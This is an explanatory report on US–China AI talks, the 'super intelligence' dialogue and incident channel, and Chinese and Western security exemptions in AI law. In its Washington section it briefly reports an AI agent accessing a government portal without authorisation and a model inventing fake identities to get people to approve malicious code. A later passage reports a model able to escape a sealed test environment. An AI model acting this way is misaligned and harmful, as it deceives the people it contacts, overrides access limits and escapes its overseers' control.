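# Trust and confidence-building in US–China talks on AI governance

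## What have the United States and China agreed about AI so far?

The United States and China have held official talks about the risks of AI since May 2024. By early December 2026, both had said that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They had also set up a dialogue on AI and promised to open a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. American officials describe a further understanding, from November 2026, about keeping humans involved in major military action. None of this limits how powerful an AI system either country may build or gives either government a way to check what the other is doing. The lack of checks matters because each government doubts that the other would keep a promise about AI.

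Only official talks between governments can produce commitments of this sort. Scholars, scientists and former officials from the two countries also hold what diplomats call Track II talks, but they cannot commit their governments to anything.

### Trust, confidence and verification

People who write about these talks often use "trust" to mean several different things. In the strict sense, trust is the belief that the other side intends to keep its word, even when it would benefit from breaking it and nobody would notice. Confidence is the belief that the other side will behave in a certain way, or that it understands a situation much as its counterpart does. Verification is checking, by technical means, records or inspection, whether a party is keeping an agreed rule.

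An American official who trusts the Chinese leadership believes that it does not want to break a promise to keep AI out of the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A colleague who lacks that trust may still be confident that the promise will hold, perhaps because Chinese commanders have their own reasons not to leave the decision to software. Verification would require looking inside China's launch procedures, which nuclear powers do not open to rivals. A government can therefore make agreements with another that it distrusts if it has enough confidence or verification to make up for the missing trust.

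A confidence-building measure is a step, usually short of a binding limit, that makes one state's conduct easier for another to interpret and so lowers the risk of misjudgment. The best-known examples come from Cold War Europe, where each alliance feared that the other might use a military exercise to hide preparations for an invasion. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, thirty-five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to announce any manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The announcements helped officers on the other side tell a scheduled exercise from preparations for an attack, and made an unannounced exercise a warning sign, without limiting troops or exercises. The Act was not a treaty, and at first no state had a right to check the announcements. The Stockholm Document of 1986 gave states the right to demand on-site inspections and lowered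 the threshold for announcements to 13,000 troops.

Most of what the United States and China have agreed about AI is the same kind of measure as the Helsinki rule, but much less detailed. The Helsinki rule specified numbers of troops and days, while the AI texts contain hardly any numbers apart from the date of the next meeting.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The official record starts with a summit in November 2023, where the two countries recognised a need for formal talks on the risks and opportunities of AI. Their representatives met in Geneva six months later, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The Geneva meeting, on 14 May 2024, was the first dialogue on AI between the two governments.

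The delegations issued no joint text. Each government published its own readout, or official summary, and the two differed in emphasis. American officials said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, compared the meeting to "setting up the table", and Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, judged the outcomes "modest". The talks then stalled, which MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, link to the mix of political and technical people in the delegations.

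In August 2024, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden, agreed with Chinese officials to hold a second round of talks, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* describes. Biden left office in January 2025 before that round took place.

Biden and President Xi Jinping made what is still the most precise US–China commitment on AI when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the yearly summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). They affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They added that both countries should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it prudently and responsibly. The Chinese and American summaries of the meeting both included the nuclear point. Such agreement between the two governments' summaries is less common than readers might expect,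 as the events of 2026 show.

The sentence covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Both armed forces remain free to use AI in early-warning systems, to analyze intelligence or to draft the options a president would see in a crisis, all of which could influence that decision even if a human formally makes it. The sentence does not cover conventional weapons. Neither government had announced any plan to let a machine order a nuclear strike, so both probably gave up little by making the promise, which also included no means of verification. It still has some value as a confidence-building measure because both leaders were willing to state one shared understanding publicly.

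### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said on 19 May that Trump and Xi had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue about it.

The summit's main product was the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May set this as the two countries' goal, founded on fairness and reciprocity. Chinese officials used much the same phrase but meant something else by it, according to *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026). Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in New York, compared the two governments' accounts and found that the Americans were promoting deals and the Chinese a doctrine,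 a result Liu called "a mutually useful ambiguity". Some of that ambiguity extended to the AI dialogue, because the leaders had agreed to talk before anyone had said publicly what the talks were for.

Quartz (2026), citing a Reuters report based on five unnamed sources, wrote in July that the first session would take place in September and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation. It would be the first official AI dialogue of Trump's presidency. The exact dates, agenda and other participants were still undecided.

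### Washington, September 2026

By September AI risk had become front-page news in both countries. In June an agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) built by the American company OpenAI had got into an Australian government portal without authorisation. In August it emerged that a model from Anthropic, also an American company, had invented fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) lists both cases among the reasons people expected the leaders to discuss AI. It also reports that, shortly before, Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media had treated American warnings as fearmongering to help the United States.

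The first session took place during the eighth round of the trade talks led by Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, held in the United States on the weekend before Xi's state visit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges in the round as "candid, in-depth and constructive", which is how the Chinese state news agency usually describes a meeting that went reasonably well. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that a commerce ministry spokesperson called the AI session the first under the trade consultation mechanism. The two countries had already held a meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024, outside that mechanism.

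Bessent and He are economic officials, and China's commerce ministry briefed the press on the session. A finance or trade official can pass a message about AI to the rest of a government, but does not command the army or the intelligence services, whose use of AI worries the other side most. At the session, the American delegation proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to count as threats to national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

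During his visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, Xi told Trump on the 24th that the two countries compete in AI but have even more room to cooperate, and that each should use its own strengths instead of putting up defences against the other. He proposed that they continue the AI dialogue, guard together against misuse and keep the technology under human control. Trump replied that AI affects the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking. Both remarks appear in Sputnik's Chinese-language report *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026).

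The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) on 26 September. AI is the seventh of the eight items in the Chinese account, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The passages on AI in the two accounts are short enough to compare almost word by word.

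| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
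| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Word for the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | The list contains no such agreement |

The core wording is nearly identical in both columns, which suggests that negotiators settled the English together and each government then adjusted it. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to count the session in the trade talks as the first. The dates differ slightly, since a meeting in October would have met the deadline in the American text but fallen outside the month given in the Chinese one.

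The one open disagreement is over what to call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had begun saying "super intelligence" instead. According to the White House, the two sides agreed to use that term, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. When reporters asked China's foreign ministry about this the next day, a spokesperson said that China "attaches importance to" the American position and respects the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson did not say that China had made the same choice.

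Among researchers, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, and no government has said that such a system exists. The White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the difference in wording may not matter. But an official who took the term in the researchers' sense could conclude that a cyberattack by an ordinary AI agent is not an "SI incident" and that no call is required. The Chinese wording does not create this risk. Neither passage defines an incident, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each government would have to tell the other.

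Both governments have also indicated that their bilateral dialogue should not be where global AI rules are made, though they differ on global rules themselves. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as writing that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Guo Jiakun, asked on 28 September whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, said China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for that, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

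In another item on the Chinese list, which does not mention AI, the two countries' militaries promised to conclude, "as soon as possible", a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. If an AI system did something alarming in a military setting, officers might well use the military channel before the one for AI incidents, and neither government has publicly explained how the two would work together. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but the analysts it cited thought the new working groups mattered because they could help stop disputes from escalating.

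### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, for about an hour, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The meeting was cordial despite underlying tensions. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened export controls to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. The head of the chip maker Nvidia had just resigned in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

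At least three versions of what the leaders agreed about AI are in circulation, and they do not match.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the loosest account of an agreement. It reports that Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest on both sides. Trump did not define the term, and the report lists no guardrails, so "minimum guardrails" could cover anything from a ban on some military uses to an intention to keep talking. The reported agreement also fits poorly with Trump's other remarks on AI in Shenzhen, where he warned that regulation could hamper innovation while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and neither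 of the readouts Xinhua published contains the phrase "minimum guardrails", so it is weak evidence of a definite agreement.

Bessent was much more specific the next day. He told the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had reached an agreement on military AI. People should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", he said, and the technology should not act autonomously in major military actions. Later in the interview, he said that no major military operation should be launched "without a human being involved". The quotations come from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Bessent counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia and said that competition over AI would not affect it.

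If that is what the leaders agreed, it goes well beyond the 2024 Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, because Bessent's version extends to conventional war. It is also vaguer. His first formula applies to "any" military decision, but his second applies only to "major" operations, which would exclude most of what armed forces do day to day. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". An officer who approves a list of several hundred targets compiled by software is involved in the decision, but whether the officer controls it depends on how much time and information he or she has. The two governments could also argue for years over what counts as a major military action, whereas the use of a nuclear weapon is a single, recognisable act.

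China's published account does not confirm any of this. The English readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The longer Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), has the same sentence and no military clause. It adds that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation. The reporters kept the American term "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's words but used "artificial intelligence" for Xi's.

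The sentence on human control appears among Xi's remarks as a proposal for what the two countries should do, not as an agreement. According to both readouts, the two sides agreed on a plan of action for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but neither readout says whether the plan will deal with AI.

The leaders may have agreed orally on the military point, and the Chinese government may have preferred not to publicise it. Another possibility is that Xi made his general remark about human control, Trump assented, and Bessent described the exchange as an agreement about war. Read literally, Xi's remark covers military AI, since it makes no exception for it. China has not contradicted Bessent in either readout. For now, the military understanding rests on the word of one American official, who had reason to present the trip as a success, so it is less well established than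 the Lima statement.

### The November exchange and the Miami summit

In September both governments promised a further exchange in the new dialogue, by or in November. Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private American body, that the dialogue had been founded at Trump's direction and that the two countries were still setting up the incident channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, carried his remarks on 11 November. It does not mention a new session of the dialogue.

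The accounts of the Shenzhen summit eight days later do not mention a meeting of delegations either. Xi called there for more communication about AI risks, and Bessent talked about the leaders' own understanding. It is unclear, then, whether delegations met in November as promised. A government could argue that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen kept the promise, since they did exchange views on AI. That would be a generous reading, because the September texts describe a standing dialogue between the two countries, and the presidents' hour together also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left little time for technical detail.

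Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The known agenda is trade. They still have to agree on reciprocal tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods and decide what follows the current tariff truce, which Ng reports will run until 10 January 2027. AsiaOne mentions no AI item for the meeting. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view".

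### Whether any of it is binding

Neither government appears to have taken on a legal obligation about AI. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is a written agreement between states governed by international law, and the test is whether the parties intended to be legally bound. The published wording gives little sign that the two governments did. The Lima statement was made public in summaries of a conversation. Each government issued its own document setting out the September commitments. The two documents use different names for the same dialogue, and the Chinese title includes the phrase "deliverables and understandings". The passages on AI contain no duties with deadlines except the November exchange, and no complaint procedure. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has no published text.

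The September texts contain one sentence about the new AI incident channel. Commentators have compared the channel to the American–Soviet hotline of 1963, which had a more formal and detailed basis. Washington and Moscow signed a memorandum to establish the hotline, with an annex that specified the cable route, the radio backup and the equipment at each end.

A commitment can work without being legally binding, as the Helsinki rule on manoeuvres did for years. But that rule was specific enough that a foreign general could notice a breach. If the Chinese government decided not to report an AI incident, or an American commander let software start an operation that others would call major, the other government could not cite a definition both had accepted. The planned memorandum between the two militaries might come closer to the 1963 model, since it is to be a single agreed document, but as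 of September they had agreed only to conclude it.

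## Which Chinese laws exempt the security services or bind companies to them?

A Chinese promise about AI would have to bind companies, ministries and the armed forces, each of which Chinese law treats differently. China's main rule on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) covers only services offered to the public, so most military, police and intelligence use falls outside it. Two statutes on data and networks leave military matters to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Other provisions require companies to help the security services on request, and sometimes to keep that help secret. Anyone in China who answers a foreign inspector's questions without official approval may be breaking the law.

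A security exemption is a clause that leaves military, intelligence or police bodies outside a rule that binds others. A duty to assist is a legal obligation on companies or citizens to help those bodies. They create different problems for a foreign government. If a promise exempts the army, the army can ignore it without breaking it. A duty to assist might let the security services get a company to do something the promise forbids, and the company might be unable to tell anyone.

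### Where the rules stop

China regulates chatbots and image generators mainly through interim measures that took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 2 applies them to services for the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, research institutions, industry associations and similar bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there, according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

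The list does not include the army, the police or the intelligence services. They fall outside the measures because they don't normally offer chatbots to the public. The measures also don't cover a bank that runs a model for its own staff, or a developer that uses its best model only in its own laboratory. The accounting firm PwC (2023) found the wording imprecise. The list might mean that the government plans separate laws for the listed bodies, but the general rule excludes anyone who serves only non-public users, listed or not.

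Article 17 requires an assessment only for public services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", whose providers must also file their algorithms with a government registry. According to Sheehan's Carnegie Endowment study, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), each filing includes a security self-assessment and an account of how the developer trained the algorithm and on which datasets. The public sees a shortened version. Sheehan found that controlling information was a central aim of this family of rules. The text of Article 17 does not require developers to check whether a model could help someone break into a power grid.

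Seven agencies issued the measures, including the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Article 16 lists public security among the departments that supervise generative AI. The police therefore help write and enforce a rule that does not cover the systems they build for their own use. None of the seven agencies commands the armed forces.

The Data Security Law of 2021 comes closer to an outright security exemption. Article 54 has the Central Military Commission draw up separate measures for protecting military data on the basis of the law (依据本法另行制定), so those measures are supposed to follow the statute. DigiChina's English translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), has "according to provisions separate from this Law", which makes it sound as if military data were wholly outside the statute.

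Article 79 of the Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the commission without any such qualification, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). This version of the law has been in force since 1 January 2026.

The *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), published in English by China Daily, applies to state bodies and includes a section of special provisions for them. Under Article 13, a state body can handle personal information without consent if it needs the information for its legal duties. Article 35 requires it to notify the people concerned, unless the law requires secrecy or notifying them would interfere with those duties. A police force training a face-recognition model on residents' photographs could probably rely on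 both exceptions, although Article 34 still limits it to what its duties require.

Companies and state bodies also face different penalties. Under the Data Security Law, regulators can fine a company up to 2 million yuan (about $290,000) for neglecting its basic security duties, and up to 10 million yuan for violations involving "core" national data. If a state body neglects its duties, Article 49 provides for sanctions on the officials responsible but no fine. Similarly, under Article 72 of the Cybersecurity Law, a higher-level agency orders the state body to correct the failure. An outsider would have little chance of learning about the order.

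A general AI law could narrow these gaps or make them permanent, but China still had no unified national statute as of 4 November, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had said that work on a comprehensive law would speed up. A spokesperson for the agency had promised much the same in July, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. Neither official was reported as mentioning the armed forces or the security services. The data and cybersecurity laws both leave military matters to the Central Military Commission, so an AI law would probably do the same.

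### Duties to assist

The National Intelligence Law is the statute that foreign governments cite most. The legislature passed it in June 2017. The current version dates from an amendment on 27 April 2018, according to China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China (2018)* (2018). The amendment did not change the articles discussed here.

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Under Article 14, intelligence agencies may require organisations and citizens to provide "necessary support, assistance and cooperation", in the law's English text. Article 5 lists these agencies as the state security organs and the intelligence arms of the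 police and the military.

Other articles strengthen these two. Article 10 allows the agencies to work at home and abroad. Article 16 allows their staff, with the right papers, to enter restricted premises, question people and inspect or take files. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs them faces a warning, up to 15 days' detention or prosecution.

The law does not list the kinds of help an agency can require. An agency might ask an AI developer for user records, which is the case most foreign critics have in mind. It might also ask for a copy of a model's weights (the trained numbers that determine how the model behaves) or for a few engineers to remove the model's safeguards. The agency could argue that any of these was "necessary".

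The law also limits the agencies. Article 8 requires them to act lawfully, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids them to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets, and Article 27 allows anyone to report them if they do. A company that received an improper request could cite all three articles. But no article requires a court to approve the request beforehand, and complaints go to the "relevant authorities", which are also part of the state. A company that complained would still have to keep the intelligence work secret.

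*Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017), written soon after the law passed, called the law's obligations "ill-defined and open-ended". The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* says citizens have a duty to cooperate. Lawyers disagree about how far the phrase "in accordance with the law" narrows Article 7, partly because some Western statutes also compel companies to help.

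Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law, which was Article 28 before the amendment and is cited that way in older commentary, says network operators "shall provide technical support and assistance" to the police and state security agencies when these are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes. A network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, so the term covers every company with an online AI product. The amendment also added Article 20, which commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, but gives companies no specific duty to test their models.

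The amended law's chapter on penalties sets no fine for refusing help under Article 30. Article 35 of the Data Security Law, however, requires organisations and individuals to cooperate when police or state security agencies obtain data for national security or a criminal case, and Article 48 allows fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $74,000) on those that refuse. These fines are small for a large AI company, so the threat of detention in the National Intelligence Law is probably a stronger reason to comply.

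Article 35 also requires the agencies to go through "strict approval procedures". DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* suggested that the draft clause could be a step towards limiting the broad power in Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law. The final text kept the procedures, which lends the idea some support. The clause would also cover model weights, because the law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form. But the text leaves the details of the procedures to unnamed "State provisions", so an outsider cannot tell how strict they are. The clause also does not cover help other than data, such as an engineer's time.

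The duties may grow under a revision of the National Defense Mobilization Law, which governs how the state draws on civilian resources for defence. Lawmakers gave the draft a second reading in August 2026. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that it clarified the rules on collecting and using relevant data.

These powers could also help China keep a promise about AI. Article 19 of the interim measures requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and to give them technical help. If a Chinese laboratory broke a limit that the government wanted to enforce, officials could find out quickly and stop it. A foreign government is therefore likely to doubt the Chinese leadership's intentions more than its ability to control these companies.

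### Secrecy rules and outside checks

The Counter-Espionage Law, which the legislature revised in April 2023, would be one obstacle for a foreign government that wanted to check for itself. The earlier version treated obtaining or passing on state secrets and intelligence as espionage. Article 4 now adds "any other document, data, material or article" related to national security, in the wording of China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). The offence covers stealing, spying out and illegally buying or providing such material, so an approved disclosure is not espionage. But the article does not define what relates to national security, so a Chinese engineer with a spreadsheet showing how often a model finds serious flaws in banking software could not be sure that it was safe to share.

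Companies that collect information for foreign clients already have reason to be careful. In the spring of 2023, around the time of the revision, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates business partners, and offices of the consultancy Capvision.

The State Secrets Law, revised in February 2024 and in force since 1 May that year, creates a second obstacle. It allows officials to classify information about science and technology. Article 64 also gives a legal basis for protecting "work secrets", which are matters that state bodies come across in their work that aren't state secrets but would do some harm if leaked. A Swedish Institute of International Affairs study (2025) of how China's intelligence law affects individuals and companies found that this extra category made the rules even less clear. If a Chinese ministry tested a model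 and found a dangerous weakness, its report could easily become a work secret, even if nobody classified it as a state secret.

Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals from giving data stored in mainland China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without the approval of the Chinese authorities. In serious cases the fine can reach 5 million yuan, ten times the maximum for refusing to give data to China's own police. A company facing conflicting demands from an American court and the Ministry of State Security therefore has a clear incentive to refuse the court. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law sets the same approval rule for personal information.

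Article 36 would not apply to an AI inspector sent by a technical agency that tests models, because such an agency is neither a court nor a police force. The company would still have to consider other rules, such as Article 31, on sending "important data" abroad.

Article 36 also requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties and agreements that China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. An AI agreement could therefore name the records an inspector may see and the Chinese office that approves their release. An outside check is still possible under the secrecy rules, but the Chinese government decides what the inspector receives.

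### An example: no release without a test

Suppose China promised that no model above a set level of capability would be released untested. If the government carried out the promise by adding a testing rule to the 2023 interim measures without changing their scope, whether the rule applied would depend on who had the model and what they did with it.

| Who has the model, and how they use it | Would the testing rule apply? |
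|---|---|
| A company offers it to the public in mainland China | Yes |
| The company uses it only in its own laboratory | No |
| The company supplies it to a few selected institutions | Probably not, since they are not "the public" |
| The company posts the weights for anyone to download | Unclear, since a download may not be a "service" |
| The police or the Ministry of State Security use it for their own work | No |
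| The armed forces use it | No; the Central Military Commission makes their rules |

The third row already has a real counterpart. In December 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax unveiled M4, an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. MiniMax found that M4 could break some modern cryptographic schemes and chain together software flaws to escape from a sealed test environment. According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), the company restricted some capabilities in the public version and planned to provide them separately to a limited set of approved Chinese research institutions. That seems a sensible precaution, but under the testing rule imagined here, the weakened version might need a test while the stronger one did not. A promise about "release" would need to define the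 word to include private supply.

Chinese companies that the rule did cover would probably obey it. Regulators took down more than 3,500 AI products between April and June 2025 in a campaign against AI misuse, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. A company that skipped the test might also be found liable in court. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that China's Supreme People's Court holds providers of generative AI software liable only if they were at fault, and ignoring a compulsory test would be fairly strong evidence of fault.

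The test might still miss the capabilities that the promise was about. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), Chinese authorities were building a safety benchmark for large models in July 2026. The benchmark addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). A model could do well on both and still be very good at breaking into computers.

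Several bodies could make an exception. The agencies that issued the interim measures could amend them without going to the legislature, though they could not amend a statute that way. The Central Military Commission would decide for the armed forces. An intelligence agency might not need an exception, because it could use Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law to require a developer to hand over a copy of an untested model, which would not be a release to the public. The central leadership for national security is above all these bodies and directs intelligence work under one law and data security policy under another. Xi Jinping heads both that leadership body and the Central Military Commission, so he could approve an exception for the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, and these statutes would not require him to announce it.

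Some foreign analysts conclude that Chinese AI rules are worthless because the party's leaders can disregard them. Sheehan thinks this argument has some basis but leads people to ignore regulations that do change how companies build their products. The example supports both points, since the rule would matter a good deal for a commercial chatbot but very little for the military and intelligence systems that American officials are likely to worry about most.

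An American inspector visiting the company might ask whether it tested a certain model before release. The company may publish its test results if they contain no secrets, and some companies do. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, and nine had one by the day of launch. The researchers noted that companies may have run tests without publishing them. An inspector who found no published result therefore could not tell whether the company had tested the model privately or not at all.

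The inspector would have to ask for internal records. An engineer who handed them over without approval would risk breaching the data and secrecy laws. Article 19 of the interim measures would require a Chinese official who had seen the records during an inspection to keep them confidential. The safest person to answer would be an official authorised by the competent authorities, who would be speaking for the government whose promise the inspector had come to check.

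Company staff might not be able to lawfully tell an inspector whether an intelligence agency had asked for an untested copy of the model, because Article 7 would oblige them to keep such a request secret. The inspector could receive accurate test records for every public model and still not learn that the agency had received an untested one. An agreement could reduce the problem by covering transfers to state agencies and requiring China to authorise staff to discuss them, though no intelligence service would welcome that.

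### Huawei, TikTok and DeepSeek

Western governments have cited these laws for years when deciding whether to allow Chinese technology. The argument first became prominent over Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. In February 2019 American officials argued that the National Intelligence Law obliged Chinese companies to cooperate with their government on intelligence. Andrus Ansip, then the European Commission's vice-president for digital affairs, made a similar point that month and added that if Europe waited for solid evidence of spying, it would be too late to act. *National Intelligence Law (China)*, a University of Hong Kong page of press extracts, records both statements.

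It also records a British cybersecurity official saying at the time that there was no evidence of Huawei gathering intelligence and no need to exclude it. Britain banned Huawei from its 5G networks in July 2020, but its stated reason was that American sanctions had made the company's chip supply less reliable. The US Federal Communications Commission did rely on Huawei's duties under Chinese law when it formally designated the company a national security threat two weeks earlier.

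In the case of the video app TikTok, the worry was about personal data rather than equipment. Congress passed a law in April 2024 requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or see it banned. When the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, it cited a congressional report that Chinese law required ByteDance to assist with intelligence work. In Europe, Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, partly because the company had not addressed the possibility that Chinese authorities could use the counter-espionage law and others to obtain Europeans' data. TikTok had itself concluded in an assessment that those laws differed materially from European standards.

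In July 2025, the Czech government barred state bodies from using products made by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Prime Minister Petr Fiala said that DeepSeek, as a Chinese company, had to cooperate with the Chinese authorities. The Czech cybersecurity agency's warning did not cover DeepSeek models that people ran on their own machines without contact with the company's servers, which makes sense because a duty to assist can only reach data that the company holds. China's foreign ministry rejects such charges, and said in February 2025 that the government had never required companies to collect or store data illegally and never would.

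Governments made these decisions without requiring proof that a Chinese agency had used Article 7 against the company concerned. They were deciding whether to accept a risk, and for some of them the existence of the legal power was enough. Their reasoning applies only partly to AI agreements. In Huawei's case, they feared that the Chinese state would secretly use the company against its foreign customers. In an AI agreement, the Chinese state would be making the promise itself, and it could break that promise without any intelligence law.

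There is little direct evidence that a government has cited these statutes as a reason to doubt an AI agreement. The published American and Chinese accounts of the talks in Geneva, Washington and Shenzhen do not mention them. Officials may have raised the point in private, or in hearings and speeches largely unrelated to the talks. People who had spent years hearing about Article 7 in connection with Huawei probably also remembered it when the subject changed to AI. But that is an inference from how the same governments treated Chinese companies, and weaker evidence than an official's statement.

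## Do Western laws contain similar exemptions?

Western laws contain similar exemptions. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes, and an international convention on AI that Western governments helped to write makes similar exceptions. American and British agencies can order companies to help them in secret. The US government has also refused to publish its framework for reviewing new AI models before release. A security exemption in Chinese law is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that China would break a promise about AI. China's weaker oversight is a better reason to discount its promises, because Chinese courts, lawmakers, journalists and companies can rarely expose or stop an abuse, while their Western counterparts sometimes can.

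### European exclusions

Article 2(3) of the EU's 2024 AI Act excludes AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of body is involved. The Act therefore doesn't cover a targeting system built only for the French army, even if a private firm builds it. Article 2(3) also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged, as the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* shows.

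This exclusion is more explicit than the one in China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which leave out the army only because they cover services for the public. Recital 24, in the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies the military part on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law already governs what armed forces do.

The European exclusion is narrower for the police. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) points out that if an intelligence service shares a system with a police force, the system no longer serves "exclusively" national security, so the Act applies. It adds that a supplier that serves both may have to build two versions. The Act still gives law enforcement several separate exceptions.

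The EU's highest court may narrow the exclusion further. It ruled in 2020 that the national security exception in EU law covers only what a state does by itself. When a government requires private companies to take part, for example by storing customers' data, EU law applies and the court can review the measure. Article 2(3) doesn't make that distinction, so according to a Verfassungsblog article, it may conflict with the court's case law. Nobody had tested this in court when the blog article appeared.

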